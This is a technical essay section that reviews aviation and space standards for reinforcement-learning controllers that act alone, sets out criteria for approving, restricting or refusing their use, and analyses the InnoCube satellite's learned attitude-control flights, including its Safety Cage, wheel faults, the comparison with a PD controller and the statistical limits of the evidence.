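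### What current guidance asks for

No published standard found in late 2026 fully covers a reinforcement-learning policy that must act alone. The table gives the position of the main documents.

| Document | Field | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover such a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS machine learning handbook | Space | Published in 2024, guidance only | Partly, through its advice on architecture |
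| EASA's proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Consultation over, no final rules | No, they cover AI that assists or works with people |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 03 | Aviation | Proposed, comments closed in August | Yes, in draft |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Aviation | Draft | No |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Aviation | Active since 2021 | Yes, if an assured system can keep it within bounds |

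For spacecraft, the nearest document is the *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry. It advises on data, training and testing, and on placing the learned model inside a "safety cage". It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without such answers. Such handbooks support ECSS standards but do not replace them. A chart by ECSS (2025) lists a standard for verifying machine learning software, with a mark that appears to mean it is still in preparation.

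The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards binding rules. In a paper for a September meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asked for evidence that a system works within a declared range of conditions, including abnormal ones and edge cases. It also asked applicants to explain how they will detect worsening performance and unexpected behaviour after approval. One question it suggested is what the system should not be used for. Designers of learned controllers could usefully answer this before a regulator asks.

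EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had ended in March and that the agency had not yet responded. EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

The concept paper is closer to the problem of silent runs. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent during the operation. It is still draft guidance, and nobody yet knows how much of it will reach the final rules.

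ARP6983 / ED-324 is a joint project of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only supervised learning, with networks that stop learning before use. The lander's policy stops learning before use but was not trained by supervised learning, so the first issue would not cover it. At that time, the committee planned to publish the first issue in June 2026 and to add reinforcement learning in a second. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the first issue as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It also listed a study of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

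The standard's first issue also excludes the most dangerous uses. Aviation grades software from A to E by how serious a failure would be, with A for catastrophic effects, and the standard covers nothing above C. It would therefore not cover a controller whose failure could crash an airliner, however that controller was trained.

American regulators are starting with even less critical uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the Federal Aviation Administration agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network has grade D, and pilots can ignore its suggestions. The case shows that a regulator can assess a network under existing rules, but it has little bearing on a controller that nobody can overrule.

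The standard that best fits the lander is an older one, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes how to assure a complex function at runtime, using a monitor and a fallback, instead of at design time. The function need not have been developed to aerospace standards, so a designer can use a learned policy and concentrate the formal evidence on the monitor and the fallback. Both must then work when the policy fails, without depending on the policy's sensor.

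### Approval, restricted use or refusal

Because the standards leave so much unspecified, operators need their own conditions for further use. They should set the tolerable failure rate before looking at the record, and fix the number of runs in advance. A team that recalculates after every run and stops as soon as the result looks good will approve too many bad controllers.

Approval for a stated range of conditions is reasonable if all of these hold:

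- The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is tolerable even with every silent run counted as a failure.
- The proof or the tested margins extend well beyond the largest disturbance on record for those conditions.
- The fallback has taken over on the real vehicle, and it can work without the policy's main sensor.
- No single false assumption would remove most of the evidence.
- The evidence belongs to the exact version that will fly.

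The upper limit on the lander's failure rate is 40%, so its record falls short if the operators tolerate only 10%. But the record does not show that the policy is bad. Restricted use suits this situation if each restriction makes up for a particular weakness in the evidence. Operators could fly one lander at a time, only when the forecast wind is well below the proof's limit and nobody is near the landing site. They could also maintain contact until five seconds before touchdown, so that the proof covers stronger winds.

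Restricted use should come with a rule for stopping. The operators might pause after any failure, any unexplained silence, or any averaged residual above 1.09 m. If the policy stays the same, another 26 runs without a failure would bring the upper limit down to 10%, provided later investigation shows that the three silent runs succeeded. If the operators never learn what happened in those three, they would need another 69 runs without a failure. Runs in light wind support approval only for light wind, so the team has to widen the operating limits in steps and gather new evidence at each step.

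It is right to refuse further use of a learned controller when a single failure would be intolerable and the argument for reliability depends on unobserved outcomes or unbounded disturbances. The same applies when an earlier failure remains unexplained and there is no independent fallback, or when the failure rate from known causes is already too high. A run that would leave no record should usually be refused too, because if it failed, the designers would lose the vehicle and learn nothing. The policy can still run in shadow mode while a conventional controller steers, so that engineers can compare the policy's proposed commands with those the vehicle carried out.

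## A full example: the learned attitude controller on the InnoCube satellite

The team that flew a learned controller on the InnoCube satellite restricted its use. They ran it for at most 15 minutes at a time, with hard limits in place, on a satellite that collects enough sunlight even when it tumbles. The controller performed attitude control, which means turning a spacecraft to a given orientation and holding it there. The project's name, LeLaR, comes from the German for "learning attitude control".

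InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and orbits about 520 km up. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the satellite turns the other way. It also carries magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field with far less force. LeLaR began after the satellite's design was complete, so the team had to work with the existing sensors and wheels. An earlier European project planned a similar test on another satellite, OPS-SAT, but ran its full learned control loop only in simulation and on the ground.

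### The policy and its training

The policy computes three wheel commands from 39 inputs, which describe the pointing error, the satellite's rotation, the wheel speeds, the magnetic field and the last command. It is a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 11,000 weights in total. The satellite's small processor evaluates it in 38 milliseconds.

Djebko and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation. The base policy's reward favoured a quick approach to the target and added a large bonus for pointing within about 1 degree of it. When the satellite's operators tightened the safety limits, the team trained the base policy further on a billion simulated seconds, or about 32 years of flight. The new reward penalised rotation faster than 10 degrees per second and abrupt changes of command.

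The table compares the final training with what the satellite met in orbit.

| Quantity | In training | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to turning (moment of inertia) | Varied by up to 15% per axis | Estimate within 2.5% of the design drawings |
| Constant gyroscope error in roll | Random, typically about 0.1 degrees per second | Unknown after calibration |
| Error in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism | Up to 25% per axis | About 24% on the worst axis |
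| Rotation at the start | Up to 5 degrees per second per axis | Up to 6.2 degrees per second |
| Delay before a wheel responds | None | Up to about 20 seconds |
| Wheels ignoring commands near zero speed | None | Several seconds at a time |
| False jumps in measured wheel speed | None | More than 150 rpm |

The team also varied the orbit slightly. They based the sensor noise on measurements from a copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, then increased it by a fifth.

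### The first test

The first test in orbit, on 30 October 2025, used the base policy. The satellite started about 149 degrees from its target, turning at over 2 degrees per second. It came within 1 degree on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed within 0.7 degrees for the remaining 276 seconds of the record.

This was already a test outside the training conditions. In training, the wheels could change speed by 336 rpm per second, but the satellite's software limited them to 50. The policy still issued commands as if the full rate were available, and the wheels delivered at most about a seventh of it. The limit weakened the control loop, much as a half-strength thruster would weaken the lander's, but the policy still reached its target.

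### Wheels that did not behave as simulated

All three effects missing from the simulator came from the wheels. On 13 December, after the motors switched on, the roll wheel responded first, then the pitch wheel, then the yaw wheel. The satellite was turning at 6.2 degrees per second when the run began, faster than at the start of any training run, though training had probably included such rates partway through simulated manoeuvres. The satellite settled within 58 seconds.

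On 8 December, the yaw wheel twice did not respond to the policy's commands for several seconds near zero speed, then caught up suddenly. Settling took 132 seconds. The false jumps in measured speed, such as the 185 rpm jump described earlier, may have mattered less. If the policy's wheel-speed inputs are scaled to the wheels' top speed of 16,400 rpm, as one of the reward formulas suggests, a jump of that size changes an input by only about 1%.

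*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, a survey published in October 2026, treats this as a good example of diagnosis from telemetry. It explains that comparing commands, wheel speeds and attitude distinguished late responses from false measurements. The method works well for a 20-second delay, which covers ten telemetry samples, but a one-second jump could fall between two samples.

In the terms used for the lander's list of disturbances, the trouble near zero speed was known but left out. The team knew before launch that the wheels could not be measured or controlled reliably below about 350 rpm. They had designed the base policy to keep the wheels near 500 rpm with the magnetorquers, but that takes more than 2,000 seconds, longer than any permitted experiment. They therefore flew only the part of the network that controls the wheels, and trained the final version with the wheels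 starting at zero.

Djebko and colleagues chose not to add the wheel faults to the simulator and retrain, because they wanted to see whether the policy could handle the faults without having been trained on them. The flights are therefore better evidence about unmodelled disturbances than flights with a retrained controller would have been.

However, these faults were fairly easy to recover from. A satellite whose wheels do nothing keeps turning at almost the same rate, with no wind to push it off target. When a wheel does respond, the policy can start again from the current attitude. The flights did not test a constant delay in every command, which would be much more dangerous because the policy would always be correcting an old error.

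### From two sets of magnetic coils to one

InnoCube behaves like a weak magnet, so the Earth's field twists it. The team estimated its strength at 0.459 ampere square metres (A·m²) along the yaw axis and much less along the other two. They planned to cancel this magnetism with both sets of magnetorquers, but that required running two control computers at once. They ruled this out for safety reasons, so they could use only one set.

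One set provides roughly 0.35 A·m² along each axis. Along the yaw axis, the difference from the original is 0.459 − 0.35 = 0.109 A·m², or 24%. The final training included errors of up to 25%, so this difference was within the simulated range.

It did so only narrowly. When the team switched on the coils one at a time in orbit, they measured strengths between 0.31 and 0.39 A·m². A coil at the bottom of that range would leave 32% uncancelled, and one at the top would leave 15%. The base policy was trained with errors of up to 10%, so if the satellite was already using one set on 30 October, that test lay outside its training range.

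Being slightly outside would hardly matter in a short run. In a field of 50 microtesla, close to the strongest at that height, the leftover magnetism exerts a torque about a hundredth of what the wheels can exert within their safety limits. But the wheels have to absorb it continuously, and if it acted in one direction for 15 minutes, it would change a wheel's speed by about 800 rpm, more than the 700 rpm allowed for the roll wheel. The real change would be smaller because the field's direction varies along the orbit, but engineers would need to check it for longer runs.

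### The Safety Cage

The team called their runtime protection the Safety Cage, following the European space handbook. It cut back commands that would have changed a wheel's speed by more than 100 rpm per second. It also limited wheel speed, at first to 1,000 rpm for yaw and pitch and 500 for roll, and later to 1,500 and 700. A separate module compared the satellite's telemetry with the limits and switched the controller off at once if rotation exceeded 20 degrees per second on any axis.

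The fallback after a shutdown was to issue no commands, turn off the wheels after a set time and wait for an operator. This suits InnoCube, whose solar panels on all four long sides generate power while it tumbles, but it would be useless for a lander.

The team chose the limits after working through possible failures. Fast rotation could bend the flexible antenna rods and weaken the radio link. Such rotation could result from bad wheel commands, switching off wheels that had built up speed, or sending wrong commands to the magnetorquers for a long time.

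The later wheel limits left a small gap in the satellite's protection. A shutdown that ends with the wheels off could push the satellite's rotation past the limit that the Safety Cage enforces, with no controller running to correct it. This is because a wheel's angular momentum passes to the satellite when the wheel stops. Based on the published figures for the wheels and the satellite's inertia, a roll wheel stopping from 700 rpm would set a stationary satellite turning at about 24 degrees per second, compared with about 17 from the original limit of 500 rpm.

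No experiment triggered a shutdown, which is good evidence that the policy stayed within the limits. It also means the experiments did not test whether the shutdown works in orbit.

### The December comparisons

In December 2025 the team compared the final policy with InnoCube's existing proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which commands a torque that grows with the pointing error and opposes rotation. One test repeated the same 120-degree turn, and the other used a list of different turns. The first turn in each test began from whatever attitude the satellite had. For the rest, the software relabelled the current attitude as the required starting attitude. A manoeuvre counted as settled once the error stayed below 1 degree on all three axes for 15 seconds.

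| Result | Repeated turns | Varied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller settled within 1 degree | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| PD controller settled within 1 degree | 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 |
| Limit at which the PD controller settled every time | 1.8 degrees | 2.0 degrees |
| Learned controller's average settling time in orbit | 66 s | 87 s |
| Its average settling time in simulation | 34 s | 50 s |

(For one of the simulated turns, the paper prints 66 seconds, but its time stamps give 96, which is the figure used here.)

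After settling, the learned controller stayed within 0.91 degrees until the next command in all 13 manoeuvres, while the other controller did so in 5. If the controllers were equally good and the manoeuvres independent, a difference at least this large in the learned controller's favour would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so the difference in accuracy is probably real.

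The comparison with the PD controller is weak evidence about learned controllers in general, because nobody had fully optimised the PD controller. InnoCube's most demanding original task needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, and the engineers tuned the PD controller by hand with no particular emphasis on performance. The team had trained the learned controller for the same 1-degree limit that they used for scoring. Djebko and colleagues present the PD results as a reference rather than a direct contest.

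The published settings suggest why the PD controller fell short. For a stationary satellite with a roll error of θ, it commands a torque of size

0.2 × 0.00399 × sin(θ/2) newton-metres

The team's simulator treats 0.000015 newton-metres as the smallest torque a wheel can deliver. The formula gives less than that for any roll error below about 2.2 degrees, so the satellite could come to rest well outside the 1-degree limit. In two of the manoeuvres it ended almost motionless in roll, 1.6 and 1.9 degrees off target. The learned controller's commands are more aggressive, so they would exceed this minimum more often. If this explanation is right, a larger gain in roll would remove much of the difference.

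The learned controller was not clearly faster either. In the three repeated turns that the PD controller completed, the PD controller took 66, 72 and 74 seconds, and the learned controller took 66, 96 and 74 seconds.

### What the scores leave out

Djebko and colleagues scored steady pointing partly because the approach to the target was hard to observe and repeat, with few experiments available and wheel faults that varied from run to run. This is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it leaves out the approach, which has the most information about the wheel faults because they mostly acted then.

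The settling times provide some of this information. Six of the seven repeated turns were meant to be identical. These six took 36 to 38 seconds to settle in simulation and 44 to 96 seconds in orbit. The starting delay cannot explain the spread, because the wheels switched on only once, before the first turn. The most likely cause is the wheels' trouble near zero speed, since they end up close to zero speed when they bring the satellite to rest. However, slow settling alone does not prove this.

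The scores also don't show how close some turns came to failing. Commands came 120 seconds apart, and each turn had to settle within 105 seconds to leave time for the 15-second check. The slowest took 96 seconds. In the varied test, the slowest turn also had nine seconds to spare.

### What the telemetry can establish

The attitude estimate in the telemetry came only from the gyroscope, and the controller steered by the same estimate. Djebko and colleagues call their accuracy figures conservative because the measurements include sensor noise and leftover bias. Random noise does make the pointing look worse than it was, but a constant bias makes it look better by hiding a real drift.

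Even the bias of 0.01 degrees per second from the earlier example would add up to 1.2 degrees in a 120-second turn, which exceeds the limit for success. The typical roll error assumed in training would add up to nearly 12 degrees. The error after calibration in orbit was probably smaller, but we can't tell from these flights by how much. The flights are evidence that the policy controlled the estimated attitude to within 1 degree, and Djebko and colleagues claim only relative control.

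The telemetry has only one sample every two seconds, so it misses half the commands. A radio pass lasts at most about 12 minutes, which was long enough for the October test but not for a complete 15-minute experiment in December, which ran from a stored list of commands. If a December run had ended in a lasting loss of contact, the ground would have had no telemetry from part of it.

All 13 manoeuvres succeeded, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, and that limit assumes the manoeuvres were independent. All 13 came from two experiments on one satellite, so a fault that depends on temperature, or on how the wheels start, could have shown up on only two occasions. If each experiment counts as one trial, there were two successes in two trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 78%.

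The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) made the much stronger claim that the team had shown AI can be "reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". The announcement was published on 11 November, before the December comparisons, and a few successful turns on a satellite that survives tumbling are not enough to show that. It also describes such systems as self-learning, but this policy changed only through training on the ground, not in orbit.

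### Tests that would strengthen each claim

Several of the missing tests would take little effort, and the satellite may still be available for them. According to the January press report *Kleiner Unisatellit seit einem Jahr im Erdorbit* (2026), a student team at the Technical University of Berlin was due to take over InnoCube after its scientific mission ended in June and run its own experiments.

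| Claim | Further record or test |
|---|---|
| The policy held the satellite itself steady, not just the gyroscope's estimate | Sun-sensor and magnetometer readings from the same runs |
| The onboard computer calculated every command correctly | All 39 inputs and the original commands for each second, for replay |
| The policy copes with the wheel faults | Simulations with the measured faults added, made worse until the policy fails |
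| One set of coils is enough | A measurement of the yaw coil's strength, and longer runs that record the build-up of wheel speed |
| The policy points more accurately than a conventional controller | A retuned PD controller, alternating with the policy in the same session |
| The policy is reliable | A list of every attempt, and 59 separate experiments without a failure to bring the limit down to 5% |
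| The Safety Cage stops a bad controller | A forced shutdown during a ground pass |

The sun sensor readings could rule out a large drift. The Sun's direction hardly changes in 15 minutes, so the readings should stay nearly constant if the satellite holds still.

Operators can test the shutdown without a faulty policy. They can change the Safety Cage's limits by radio, so they could lower the rotation limit to 3 degrees per second, command an ordinary turn, and check whether the controller switches off.

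The simulations with added wheel faults should come first, because they need no time on the satellite. If they reproduce settling times of 44 to 96 seconds, the wheels probably explain the gap between simulation and orbit. If the simulated turns still take less than 40 seconds, some other cause, not yet identified, was slowing the satellite down.
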